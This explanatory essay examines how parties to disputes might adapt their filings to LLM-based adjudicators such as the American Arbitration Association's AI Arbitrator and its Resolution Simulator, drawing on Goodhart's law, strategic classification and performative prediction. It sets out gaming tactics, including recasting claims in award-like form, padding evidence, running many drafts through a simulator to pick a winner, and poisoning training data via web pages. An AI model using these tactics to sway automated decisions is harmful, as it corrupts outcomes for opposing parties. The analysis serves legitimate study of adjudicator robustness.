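# How litigants adapt to predictable automated adjudicators

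## Automated adjudicators and how they are compared with human judges

An automated adjudicator is a computer system that decides a dispute or claim, or drafts a decision for a person to review. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to read and write language. Courts, arbitration bodies and researchers want to know whether such systems decide as well as human judges do. The usual test is to give the system a case that judges have already decided and compare the answers. In two widely discussed experiments of this kind, the system followed the law more closely than the judges did.

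Accuracy on the old case files used in these tests may be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, because people wrote the old files for human readers and had no reason to study a machine. Once a machine decides real cases and treats similar filings consistently, litigants have a reason to learn what it responds to. They can then shape their filings, evidence, conduct and choice of cases to suit it.

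### What goes in and what comes out

An automated adjudicator works from a case file containing a claim, a reply, exhibits, and the legal authorities each side relies on. An LLM-based system also uses material the parties did not submit, mainly the operator's instructions and what the model learned in training. The output may be a full decision with reasons, or just a summary of the evidence or a list of disputed issues, for example.

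*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a survey of court technology in Brazil, China and the United States, separates predictive tools, which classify cases and find patterns in past outcomes, from generative tools, which write text. A predictive tool typically works from a set list of recorded features, and a party can influence the result only through those. An LLM processes the whole filing, so any sentence might in principle affect the result.

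Some automated tools issue decisions with legal force, while others only produce drafts, which a human can change or discard before issuing a decision. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, use the term "simulated judgments" for one kind of drafting, in which an LLM contributes to the judicial opinion while the judge keeps control of the reasoning and responsibility for the outcome.

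That control depends on what the judge does with the draft. People who review machine recommendations often show "automation bias", a tendency to accept the machine's conclusion even when it contains errors, and Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could go from deciding cases to checking drafts. If a reviewer signs nearly every draft unchanged, a party can sway the decision by swaying the draft. *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Law360, June 2026) discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious error, such as an invented citation.

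Most of the AI tools courts use today help with drafting. Brazilian courts, which face one of the highest litigation rates in the world, build their own generative systems for core judicial work, including the court assistant Galileu. Chinese courts use software that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, and some regions offer what Ferrari and her co-authors call "robojudges". American courts have moved more slowly, through local pilots and individual judges' experiments. Even so, surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner.

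### The AI Arbitrator

The clearest example of a working system comes from arbitration, in which two parties agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision (the "award") in place of a court's. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* went live in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), described it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards. The association built it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

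A case moves through the system in roughly this order:

1. The claimant files on the association's platform and the respondent answers. Both must agree to use the AI Arbitrator; if either declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side submits a position statement with its arguments, evidence and legal authority.
3. The system summarizes the claims, exhibits and law. The parties confirm these summaries or correct them.
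4. The system produces a wider account of the case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator's benefit.
5. The system prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator reviews and edits, and then an analysis of each issue, on which the arbitrator can give the system feedback.
6. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it where necessary, and issues it.

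The parties see only the final award, not the analyses in step 5 or the draft in step 6. They can get a hint beforehand from the Resolution Simulator, which the association also sells and which uses the same system to model how an arbitrator might view a case. The association insists that the human always decides, but by its own description the system produces the first version of almost everything the human works from, including the reasoning.

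The service takes only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can resolve on documents alone. Mayer Brown points out that this excludes any case that depends on a witness's credibility. The documents-only restriction also means that the system responds only to text or exhibits that a party wrote or selected. In February 2026, the law firm Akin wrote in *International Arbitration* that the option covered only low-value claims without complex issues, and that the association planned to extend it to other industries and higher-value claims during the year. In June 2026, the association's page still described two-party, documents-only construction cases.

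The selling points are speed and cost. The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Akin also relays the association's projection that a typical low-value case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a considerably larger time saving. None of these figures measures whether the awards are correct.

### How a historical comparison works

Researchers usually test whether an automated adjudicator's decisions are right through historical comparison, which means running it on past case files and comparing its decisions with those of human judges or with what the law requires. They take a case that people have already decided, remove the decision, give the model the remaining materials, instruct it to act as the judge, and record what it does. A model that agrees with human judges 95% of the time has reproduced their mistakes along with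 their good decisions. Scoring decisions against the law can show that a model does better than the judges, but only where the researchers are confident that they know what the law requires.

The best-known example is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which reuses an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published in 2016 with 31 US federal judges as subjects. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, adapted from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant, which should be legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, which should matter a good deal. This 2 × 2 factorial design produced four versions of the case, and comparing decisions across them shows which of the two factors influenced the decision-maker.

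Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the same exercise and the same packet as the judges. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) lists the packet's contents as a statement of facts, the briefs, the lower court's opinion and the statute. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call the model a "formalist" judge, one that applies legal rules without regard to wider considerations such as fairness or compassion.

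The 31 judges were spread over four versions, with fewer than eight per version on average, so the human sample is small. *Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up by the same pair, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a different kind of problem. A passenger sues after a crash in a friend's car, and the judge must decide which state's law governs the claim. Subjects sat as judges in either Wyoming or South Dakota and chose between the law of Kansas and the law of Nebraska. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing doctrine was a rule (a fixed test that leaves little room for choice) or a standard (a looser test that requires weighing several considerations). GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, according to Lawtee's summary of the paper in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Google's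 Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The judges did make errors, somewhat more under the standard than under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Posner and Saran use "error" for any departure from the law, though they concede that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. Law students also apply the law rigidly, and in the lecture Posner asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Posner and Saran (2025) argue in their shorter account of the first experiment, in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, that courts should use AI to support human judgment and should not try to replicate it in full.

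Even if everyone agreed that formalism was the ideal, both experiments would have another limitation, because the materials were fixed before the model saw them. Nobody on either side of the war crimes appeal knew that GPT-4o would decide it, and no lawyer redrafted a brief after seeing how the model had treated the last one. Posner and Saran describe their conditions as "nearly identical" to those the judges had faced, which is right for comparing two decision-makers on the same inputs. But their experiment cannot show how the inputs would change if the model replaced the judges.

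Sympathy, an irrelevant factor, did not sway GPT-4o, which is evidence against the idea that LLMs are easily influenced. But scholars chose to test sympathy because they suspected that it sways people. An advocate facing GPT-4o would look for whatever sways GPT-4o, and neither experiment included such a search.

### The objection in full

The argument has four premises. The adjudicator is predictable, because the same model with the same instructions handles many cases. Parties can find out, or guess, some of what it responds to. The likely gain from acting on that knowledge outweighs the effort and expense. Some of what the adjudicator responds to has nothing to do with who deserves to win. If all four hold, the files that arrive after the adjudicator goes into use will differ from the test files in ways that produce more wrong decisions, so the test score will overstate how well it performs.

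When a test compares the machine with human judges on real case files, it measures them under different conditions. Lawyers have had centuries to adapt to human judges, and the files reflect that effort. The judges' record therefore shows how they decide when the advocacy is aimed at them, while the machine is tested on advocacy aimed at somebody else. The objection does not show that machines are worse than judges, and the size of the gap is unknown until the premises have been checked one at a time.

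Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, criticizes the assumption that a computer can replace a judge if it yields the same outcomes for the same reasons. In computer science, two systems are "behaviorally equivalent" if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Blass argues that equivalence always depends on who is watching and what they observe. Someone who compares only the decisions will miss changes in how people approach the court. Blass also warns that people who understand a system's inner workings can take advantage of it.

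One of his examples, a reform of malpractice law, doesn't involve computers. When legislators capped the noneconomic damages (for pain and suffering, say) that patients could recover, attorneys developed new ways of calculating economic losses, which had no cap. Awards for economic damages rose sharply and offset part of the intended saving. Applying the cap to old verdicts would therefore have given a wrong estimate of the reform's effect, and a historical comparison might be wrong for the same reason.

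Judge Kevin Newsom (2024), a federal appellate judge, raised the possibility that "lawyers, judges, and would-be litigants might try to manipulate LLMs" in a concurrence in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. One question in the case was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The court decided the appeal on another ground, but Newsom wrote separately about having put the question to ChatGPT and Google's Bard. He thought LLMs might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words, as one aid alongside dictionaries, and listed manipulation among the possible drawbacks.

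Newsom considered two kinds of manipulation. Lawyers and judges might try different models, or reword their queries, until they got the answer they wanted. He called this "an evergreen issue", since people already shop for dictionary definitions, and he thought that disclosing every query and answer would limit it. Litigants might also try to corrupt the text on which companies train their models. He considered this a real concern but hardly insurmountable, because training data usually stop at a cutoff date and so are hard to corrupt after a dispute arises, and because a litigant would have to skew a body of hundreds of billions of words. Querying several models would reduce the danger further.

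Critics have challenged the second reassurance. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, a panel speaker cited work by Google researchers suggesting that small, cheap changes to web pages can plant a false fact in a model's output. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object instead that private interests shape LLMs from the start.

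Little of Newsom's analysis, however, carries over to automated adjudicators. In his proposal the judge writes the query, so a litigant who wants to influence the answer has to manipulate the training data. With a system like the AI Arbitrator, the litigant's own filing is part of the model's input, and cutoff dates and the volume of training text offer no protection against influence through that filing. Newsom noted that models can be sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and he advised judges to try several wordings and report the range of results. When the parties supply much of the wording, they can exploit that sensitivity. Newsom was not addressing this situation, and he said emphatically that he was not proposing that judges let an LLM decide cases.

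### Gaming and improvement

Strategic adaptation is any change a party makes because of what it knows or guesses about how the decision-maker decides. Much of it is what courts ask for. Adaptation is called improvement when it makes the case more deserving or shows its merits more clearly, and gaming when it wins a better decision without making the case any more deserving.

Suppose a contractor did extra work on the owner's written instruction and now wants payment. She learns that the system gives weight to signed change orders, so she pulls hers out of a 400-page exhibit, puts it first and cites it by page, which makes her good claim easier to see. On her next project she gets the signature before the work begins, which gives her a better claim. Both changes are improvements, whether the arbitrator is human or automated.

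Now suppose that a second contractor did extra work that nobody had authorized. He suspects that the system favors statements that read like its training material, so he has a chatbot recast his claim in the form of a finished award, with numbered findings and a confident conclusion. His evidence is exactly what it was before. If the recast version wins where the plain one would have lost, he has gamed the system. (The weakness is hypothetical; the example only fixes the meaning of the word.)

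The same act can be good pleading or gaming. A well-organized chronology helps an honest party to be understood and helps a dishonest one to hide damaging events. In the AI Arbitrator's third step, parties correct the machine's summaries. This is useful because parties often feel that the decision-maker never grasped their argument, but it also gives each side a second chance to choose the words the system will work from. The filing alone does not show whether a party has pleaded well or gamed the system. One also has to know who ought to have won, and a test that counted every changed outcome as gaming would wrongly include good pleading.

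## Why accuracy on past cases can fall once parties respond

Economists encountered this problem long before automated adjudicators existed. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) takes this line as its starting point. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the claim that a measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to influence it.

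*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that picks promising students by the number of books in their homes. This could in theory work, because children do better at school when their parents own more books. But books are cheap, so once parents heard about the rule, some would buy books nobody reads, and the number of books would no longer be a good predictor of how well a child does.

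An automated adjudicator scores well on past cases because it responds to features of a filing that were correlated with good claims in those cases. That correlation may not hold once parties learn which features matter, so high accuracy on past cases doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new ones.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas made a sharper version of the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Large statistical models of the economy were forecasting the near future well, and economists were also using them to compare policies that no government had tried. The models implied, for instance, that a country could keep employment higher by accepting lasting inflation. Lucas argued that good short-term forecasts were no evidence that the models could compare untried policies, because their parameters reflect decisions people made under the old policy, and people decide differently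 under a new one.

One of his examples concerns household spending. Suppose families spend a fixed share k of the income they expect to last and ignore windfalls. An economist who relates spending to current income will then estimate that families spend, out of each extra dollar,

k × (variance of lasting income) ÷ (variance of lasting income + variance of windfalls).

With k at 0.9 and variances of 8 and 2 (invented figures), the estimate is 72 cents. If the government starts sending irregular one-off payments and the windfall variance rises from 2 to 8, the same calculation gives 45 cents. The families' habits have not changed, but the estimate has, because it depends on the policy in force when the economist measures it.

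Lucas's criticism applies even to carefully estimated models, because a model could fit the old regime perfectly and still give misleading predictions about the new one. Historical comparisons have the same limit, and adding more cases does not remove it. Testing the system on ten thousand old files instead of a hundred would measure its accuracy on old files more precisely, but it would not show how accurate the system is under the new regime, since all the files would come from the old one.

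### Which kinds of Goodhart effect occur in litigation

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to group together as Goodhart's law. They imagine a regulator who has a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy for it, M. For a court, G would be how much a claim deserves to succeed, and M would be how strong it looks to the decision-maker.

In the simplest mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise. Claims that look very strong are then both better and luckier than average, so they are usually a little worse than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable. Old files contain the same noise, and the test score already reflects it, so the effect alone does not support the objection to historical comparisons. But parties can make the effect worse. For example, a lawyer who generates thirty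 versions of a brief and files the one that a copy of the system rates highest is partly selecting for favorable noise.

How much that matters depends on how large the noise can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise follows a normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than that, and more common than very large differences in merit, the effect can become so strong that, among the top-scoring cases, higher scores go with lower true value. So it matters whether a few rare phrases or formats can greatly change an LLM's assessment, which is hard to tell from an average error rate on ordinary files.

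Extremal effects arise when cases fall outside the range where anyone tested the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behavior can change sharply once someone optimizes hard enough. In litigation, the risk comes from kinds of filings that the past cases did not include, such as a brief that one LLM has rewritten hundreds of times to persuade another.

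In a causal effect, the regulator's own action weakens the correlation between a feature and valid claims. Tidy exhibits might go with valid construction claims because careful contractors both keep good records and do the work properly. If the filing platform sorted everyone's exhibits automatically, tidiness would no longer distinguish the careful contractors, even if no party tried to game anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, describes a similar problem with answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, but selecting for length will produce longer answers that are no better.

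The objection relies mainly on the adversarial mechanism, in which somebody with different goals reacts to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a (possibly apocryphal) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model, the agent changes a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant in the original data. This closely fits an automated adjudicator. No claimant in the old files chose words to suit this particular machine, so a tester can't learn from those files what such words would do.

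### A model of parties who respond

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of decision rules whose subjects can spend money or effort to change their features. It makes the adversarial case calculable. Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant" that can be applied to a claim.

1. The claim has features x. It also has a correct answer h(x), which is +1 if the claim is valid and −1 if it is not.
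2. The Jury publishes a rule f, which grants (+1) or refuses (−1) any set of features.
3. The party sees the rule and may change its features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′). Leaving them alone costs nothing.
4. The party picks the x′ that makes f(x′) − c(x, x′) as large as possible. This choice is its best response, Δ(x).
5. The Jury's accuracy is the share of claims for which f(Δ(x)) = h(x).

Accuracy on past cases measures how often f(x) = h(x), without steps 3 and 4. Moving from refusal (−1) to grant (+1) is worth 2 to a party, so a party that would lose changes its features only if it can reach a winning set for less than 2. The parties that do so account for the entire difference between accuracy on past cases and accuracy after parties respond.

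Suppose a claim is valid if it has at least five genuine supporting documents, and a system grants any claim that appears to have five. It decides every past file correctly. Now suppose parties can add fake supporting documents at a cost of 1 each. A party with four genuine documents pays 1 and wins a claim it should lose. A party with three would have to pay 2, which is at least as much as winning is worth, so it adds none. If a chatbot cuts the cost to 0.5 per document, parties with two or three genuine documents also gain by adding fakes. The system then wrongly grants more new claims, even though its rule is the same and it still decides every past file correctly.

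Changing a submission can take time and fees, and it can also mean giving up something valuable. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam, and simulated the gaming. They assumed that a spammer could easily add words but would lose a lot by removing a web link, since spam without its link generates no sales. Similarly, a litigant can reword a claim with almost no effort, but may give up a significant sum by dropping a weak part of it to make the rest look more credible.

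The model assumes a party who knows the rule exactly and can calculate the best reply to it. Even the company that built an LLM could not write down the rule it follows, so actual parties would find fewer of the profitable changes. The model also measures the Jury's accuracy against the party's original features, so no change can make a claim more deserving. It therefore leaves out the contractor who responds to the system by getting a signature before starting the next job.

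### When the ranking reverses

An AI and human judges both lose accuracy when parties game them, so whether an AI that was more accurate on past cases stays more accurate depends on how much each loses. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 claims are valid. On past files, the AI grants 450 valid claims and 50 invalid ones, so 90% of its decisions are correct. Human judges grant 425 valid claims and 75 invalid ones, so 85% of theirs are correct. Once parties adapt to the AI, it grants 30 more valid claims and 200 more invalid ones, and its accuracy falls to 73%. When parties adapt to human judges instead, the judges grant 10 more valid claims and 60 more invalid ones, and their accuracy falls to 80%.

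| | AI, past files | AI, after adaptation | Humans, past files | Humans, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims granted | 450 | 480 | 425 | 435 |
| Invalid claims granted | 50 | 250 | 75 | 135 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 730 | 850 | 800 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 73% | 85% | 80% |

Correct decisions are the valid claims granted plus the invalid claims refused. The AI starts five points ahead and ends seven points behind.

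To get the general condition, call the accuracy on past files A for the AI and H for the humans. Call their net losses from adaptation L(A) and L(H). A net loss is the number of right decisions that adaptation turns wrong, minus the number of wrong ones it turns right, as a share of all claims. The humans come out ahead if

A − L(A) < H − L(H), which is the same as L(A) − L(H) > A − H.

The humans therefore end up more accurate than the AI only if the AI's net loss exceeds theirs by more than its original lead. In the example, the AI loses 17 points (200 − 30 = 170 claims) and the humans lose 5, so the difference is 12 points, which is more than the AI's original lead of 5. If the AI had lost only 10 points, the two would have tied at 80%.

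Human judges can also lose accuracy as parties adapt, so it would be a mistake to assume that L(H) is zero. Their 85% already reflects whatever accuracy they lost to past adaptation, but lawyers keep adapting, and a chatbot that helps them write for a machine can also help them write for a person. Evidence that parties can game the AI shows that L(A) is positive, but not that it exceeds L(H) by enough to offset the AI's lead on past cases.

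The conclusion that the humans do better after adaptation also depends on treating the two kinds of error as equally bad. After adaptation, the AI wrongly refuses 20 valid claims and wrongly grants 250 invalid ones, while the humans wrongly refuse 65 and wrongly grant 135. Someone who thought a wrongful refusal was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful grant would still prefer the AI. The example also assumes a fixed pool of claims, although parties choose which disputes to bring.

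### When adaptation raises accuracy

Adaptation can also raise accuracy. If it had brought the AI 40 more successful valid claims and only 10 more invalid ones, the AI's accuracy would have risen to 93%, and the historical comparison would have understated its performance.

The document-counting rule shows how this can happen even when every change is padding. If padding still costs 1 per document but the system demands six documents instead of five, the rule looks worse on past files because it refuses every valid claim with exactly five. Once parties respond, those claimants add one document and win, while a claimant with four would need to add two, at a cost of 2, and does not bother. The stricter rule now makes no mistakes, while the five-document rule, which was perfect on the old files, makes many. Hardt and colleagues designed algorithms that search for such rules. They also point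 out that the two players' interests often coincide. For example, a good student and a good college both want the student admitted.

Adaptation is most likely to help when the deserving party can easily make the change and the undeserving party cannot. A contractor who has a signed change order can find it in an afternoon, while one who never got a signature would have to forge it and risk prosecution. Fluent legal prose does not separate the two, because either can get it from a chatbot just as easily.

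However, adaptation can do little to improve a decision-maker that is already accurate. On past files, the AI in the example refused 50 valid claims and 450 invalid ones. Adaptation by claimants can correct at most the 50 wrong refusals, but it can turn as many as 450 correct refusals into wrong approvals. For accuracy to stay the same, adaptation would have to be nine times as likely to reverse the refusal of a valid claim as that of an invalid one. In the example, it reversed 60% of the refusals of valid claims and 44% of the refusals of invalid ones, so accuracy fell by 17 points even though valid claims benefited at a higher rate.

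### Strategic change and ordinary drift

Accuracy can also fall when nobody is trying to game the system. As the law changes and new kinds of dispute appear, a system trained on older cases becomes less accurate. Lucas acknowledged that the parameters of economic models similarly shift partly because technology changes. Researchers who predict the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights have measured how large this effect can be. Their programs use a case description to predict whether the court found a violation. Since these predictions don't decide cases, applicants have no reason to tailor their writing to the programs.

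An early study by Aletras and colleagues in 2016 reported 79% accuracy on 584 cases, but *The Judge Variable* (2025) recounts that it drew criticism at once. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) notes that the study divided its cases at random instead of by date. A program may then train on rulings from 2014 and be tested on rulings from 2010, which no real forecaster could do. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) reports 68.83% accuracy for another predictor of the same court's rulings, on a test set meant to be realistic. Its developers estimated that the court would get over 30% of its rulings wrong if it relied on the program.

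In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues trained three programs on cases from 2000 up to a given year and tested them on the next year's cases. One, a neural language model adapted to long documents, was right on 84% of the 2018 cases, 92% of the 2019 cases and 56% of the 2020 cases. The other two also did much worse in 2020. The researchers checked the length and vocabulary of the judgments, the mix of countries and the court's policies, but found no explanation. If an AI judge's accuracy had fallen by 36 points in its first year, its operator would probably have blamed the litigants, but they could not have caused this fall.

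The same experiment showed another way that accuracy on past cases can be misleading. The figures above come from tests using the facts as stated in the final judgment. When the programs instead used summaries the court had written while the case was pending, the same model's accuracy on the 2019 cases fell from 92% to 65%. Shortening the facts taken from the judgments made little difference to the simplest program's accuracy, so the amount of text was probably not the cause. Medvedeva and colleagues suspect that the ruling affects how the court words the facts. The earlier summaries also give only the applicant's side, which must account for some of the gap. Either way, a system tested on facts written after the decision has an easier task than it would have in actual use.

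Strategic change, unlike drift, depends on who is deciding. Suppose one region adopts an AI judge while a similar region keeps its human judges, and researchers quietly run the same AI on the second region's files without using its answers. If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 73% in the first region and from 90% to 84% in the second, then about 6 points of the first region's 17-point drop are drift and 11 are a response to the AI. (These figures are also invented.) The method fails if the same lawyers practice in both regions and bring their new habits to the second.

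### Whether retraining solves the problem

The standard remedy for drift is to retrain the system on recent cases. JURI SAYS, an online predictor for the same human rights court, works this way (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, *JURI SAYS*). It learns from its mistakes every month, according to its home page as quoted by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law. Retraining suits drift because the law does not change in response to the predictor. Litigants would adapt to an AI judge, so each retrained version would face a changed set of filings.

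*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when a prediction influences the thing it predicts, and calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of this framework.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the settings of a rule and D(θ) for the mix of cases that arrives when that rule is in force. In ordinary machine learning, the goal is to find the rule with the smallest average error on one fixed mix, whereas they measure each rule's error on the mix that the rule brings about. A historical comparison tests the AI's rule on the mix that human judges brought about.

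A rule is stable if no other rule would do better on the cases that arise under it, so retraining would return the same rule. A stable rule can still be a bad one. Suppose that, in the system that demands five documents, each padding document costs 1, and that 40 claims have four genuine documents and 60 have five. After parties respond, all 100 claims show exactly five documents, but only 60 are valid. On these files, a bar of five produces 40 errors and a bar of six would produce 60, so retraining keeps the bar at five. Yet a bar of six would have produced no errors once parties had responded to it.

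Repeated retraining may also never settle. In the simplest example that Perdomo and colleagues give, the system predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Each retrained version learns from the outcomes that the previous version caused, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A similar cycle could occur with a style of writing that careful parties use. The system rewards the style, everyone adopts it, and retraining removes the reward. Parties who adopted the style for the reward then drop it, so in the next batch of files it is again a sign of a careful party.

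Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining quickly reaches a single stable rule under three conditions. The measure of error must change smoothly with the rule and with the data. It must also be strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, so that each batch of cases has a single best rule. A small change in the rule must also cause only a small change in the filings. This sensitivity, ε, must be less than γ/β, where γ measures how steeply the bowl curves and β how smooth the error is. Under similar conditions, the stable rule is also close to the best one. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining can go on for ever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a recent survey, likewise finds no guarantee that retraining will settle in that case.

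"Performative Prediction" also reports a simulation using credit records from about 18,000 people, who could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. The decision rule settled within a few rounds of retraining when features were hard to change, but never settled when they were easy to change. This is discouraging for an LLM that decides on documents, since rewording a document is about as easy as a change can be. The paper's proof that retraining settles also assumes a bowl-shaped loss function, which large neural networks don't have.

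*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that stability is possible without these conditions. An operator can retrain on the entire history of cases, keep every past version, and use one of them at random for each new case. On average, that mixture is stable however people respond. The result needs a mixture because a single stable rule may not exist. As before, stability does not guarantee accuracy.

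All this work assumes that somebody eventually learns the right answers, as a bank does when it finds out which borrowers defaulted. But a court seldom gets independent confirmation of who deserved to win, so a system retrained on its own awards would treat claims as valid even if litigants had won them by gaming it.

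## How parties learn what the system responds to

Litigants have to find out what an automated adjudicator responds to, unlike the parties in the mathematical model of strategic classification, who know the decision rule exactly. How much litigants can learn depends on their access to the system. The best access comes from a simulator provided by the operator. Without one, a party can run a public model privately, study past decisions, compare the results of its own filings, or obtain the system's instructions. Several of these methods allow probing, which means submitting many variants of a case to the system, or to a copy of it, to learn what changes the outcome.

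### The Resolution Simulator

In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that "uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator", the association's system for drafting awards. One party can use the simulator without the other's consent, and the result is not binding. The law firm Dechert wrote in April that the tool would be available in June, but the association's *Resolution Simulator* page lists August. The tool covers documents-only commercial and construction cases, but not international cases or disputes between health insurers and hospitals.

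The simulator's user uploads both sides' claims, evidence and legal authority, then reviews and edits the issues that the AI has identified. The simulator returns a decision and an analysis of each issue, with citations to the record, whereas parties to a real case see only the final award. Someone who loses in the simulator can see which issue they lost on, rewrite that part and try again.

It is unclear how often parties can try again, because the announcement, the product page and the association's overview, *Resolution Simulator Powered by the AI Arbitrator* (2026), do not give a price or a limit on the number of runs. The limit matters because one run gives a party only a forecast, but fifty would let it keep revising its filing until it wins in the simulation.

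In the simulator, one party supplies the materials for both sides, whereas a real opponent would write its own submission and correct the AI's summary of it. No human arbitrator reviews or edits the simulated decision. The tool therefore predicts the AI's draft better than the final award, and the difference depends on how often arbitrators change the drafts.

The association says its tool is meant to help legal teams understand how an arbitrator might see a dispute, plan their legal or negotiating strategy, and decide whether to settle. According to its product page, parties can also use the tool for "testing strategies" and can run it before or during an arbitration. Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* (February 2026) that many parties were eager to run the AI Arbitrator on their own evidence. Only one real case had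 entered the system by then.

Dechert advises clients to test their "dispute packages" in the simulator and to make them easy for an AI to read, with clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and concise position statements. Most human arbitrators would welcome these changes too, so they mainly improve the submission. But the simulator shows only whether a revision helped, and a party that finds a helpful revision has no reason to ask whether it improved the submission or gamed the system.

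### Forecasts and settlement

The best argument for the simulator is that disputes often go to a hearing because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose a contractor claims $100,000 and arbitration would cost each side $10,000. The contractor puts her chance of winning at 70%, so she won't settle for less than $60,000. The owner puts it at 40% and won't pay more than $50,000. If both believed a forecast of 55%, she would accept anything above $45,000 and he would pay up to $65,000, leaving plenty of room for a deal. McCormack told The Verge, more broadly, that a more predictable legal system would have fewer disputes because people could plan around the rules.

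Forecasts may also help people who currently have none. A lawyer who has handled two hundred construction arbitrations has a fair idea of how they end, but a subcontractor in a first dispute does not. McCormack said that people without lawyers filed twice as many commercial and construction cases in January 2026 as in January 2025, but that the month might have been unusual.

However, the settlement argument holds only if both sides believe the same forecast, and a tool for one party does not guarantee that. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine* warns that the AI may reinforce the submitting party's story, and that a party with more resources could use a simulated decision to push its opponent into a bad settlement. The opponent also can't tell whether the decision it is shown came from the first run or was the most favorable of many. The article compares the simulator with SCC Express,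 a Swedish service that both parties must agree to use, in which a human expert gives a non-binding assessment within 21 days. In June 2026, McCormack told Lawyerist, a podcast for law firms, that the association also planned a version for two parties to use together. That version would be better for settlement but less useful for private rehearsal.

### Choosing among ten drafts

Suppose a party asks a chatbot for ten drafts of the same claim and tests each one in a simulator that copies the real system faithfully. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is

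1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

With the same evidence, a party that tests ten drafts and files one that succeeded wins 97% of the time, compared with 30% for a party that files its first draft untested.

This calculation assumes above all that the real system will repeat the simulated verdict. If it repeats only 60% of simulated wins, the party's chance falls to about 58%. If the outcome of each run is random, so that a draft that has just won still has only a 30% chance next time, testing drafts gains nothing. The calculation also assumes that runs are cheap, that the opponent files roughly what the party uploaded for the opponent in the simulation, and that the human arbitrator does not change the result.

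The drafts must also be independent, which is unlikely when they all describe the same facts. If the merits alone decided the outcome, all ten drafts would win in 30% of cases and all ten would lose in the rest, so ten would be no better than one. If instead half of all claims would lose however they were worded, and each draft of the other claims had an independent 60% chance, one draft would win 30% of the time and at least one of ten would win about 50% of the time. The gain from testing therefore depends on how much wording alone can change the verdict.

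With independent drafts, testing helps weak claims the most:

| Chance that a single draft wins | Chance with 10 drafts | Chance with 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

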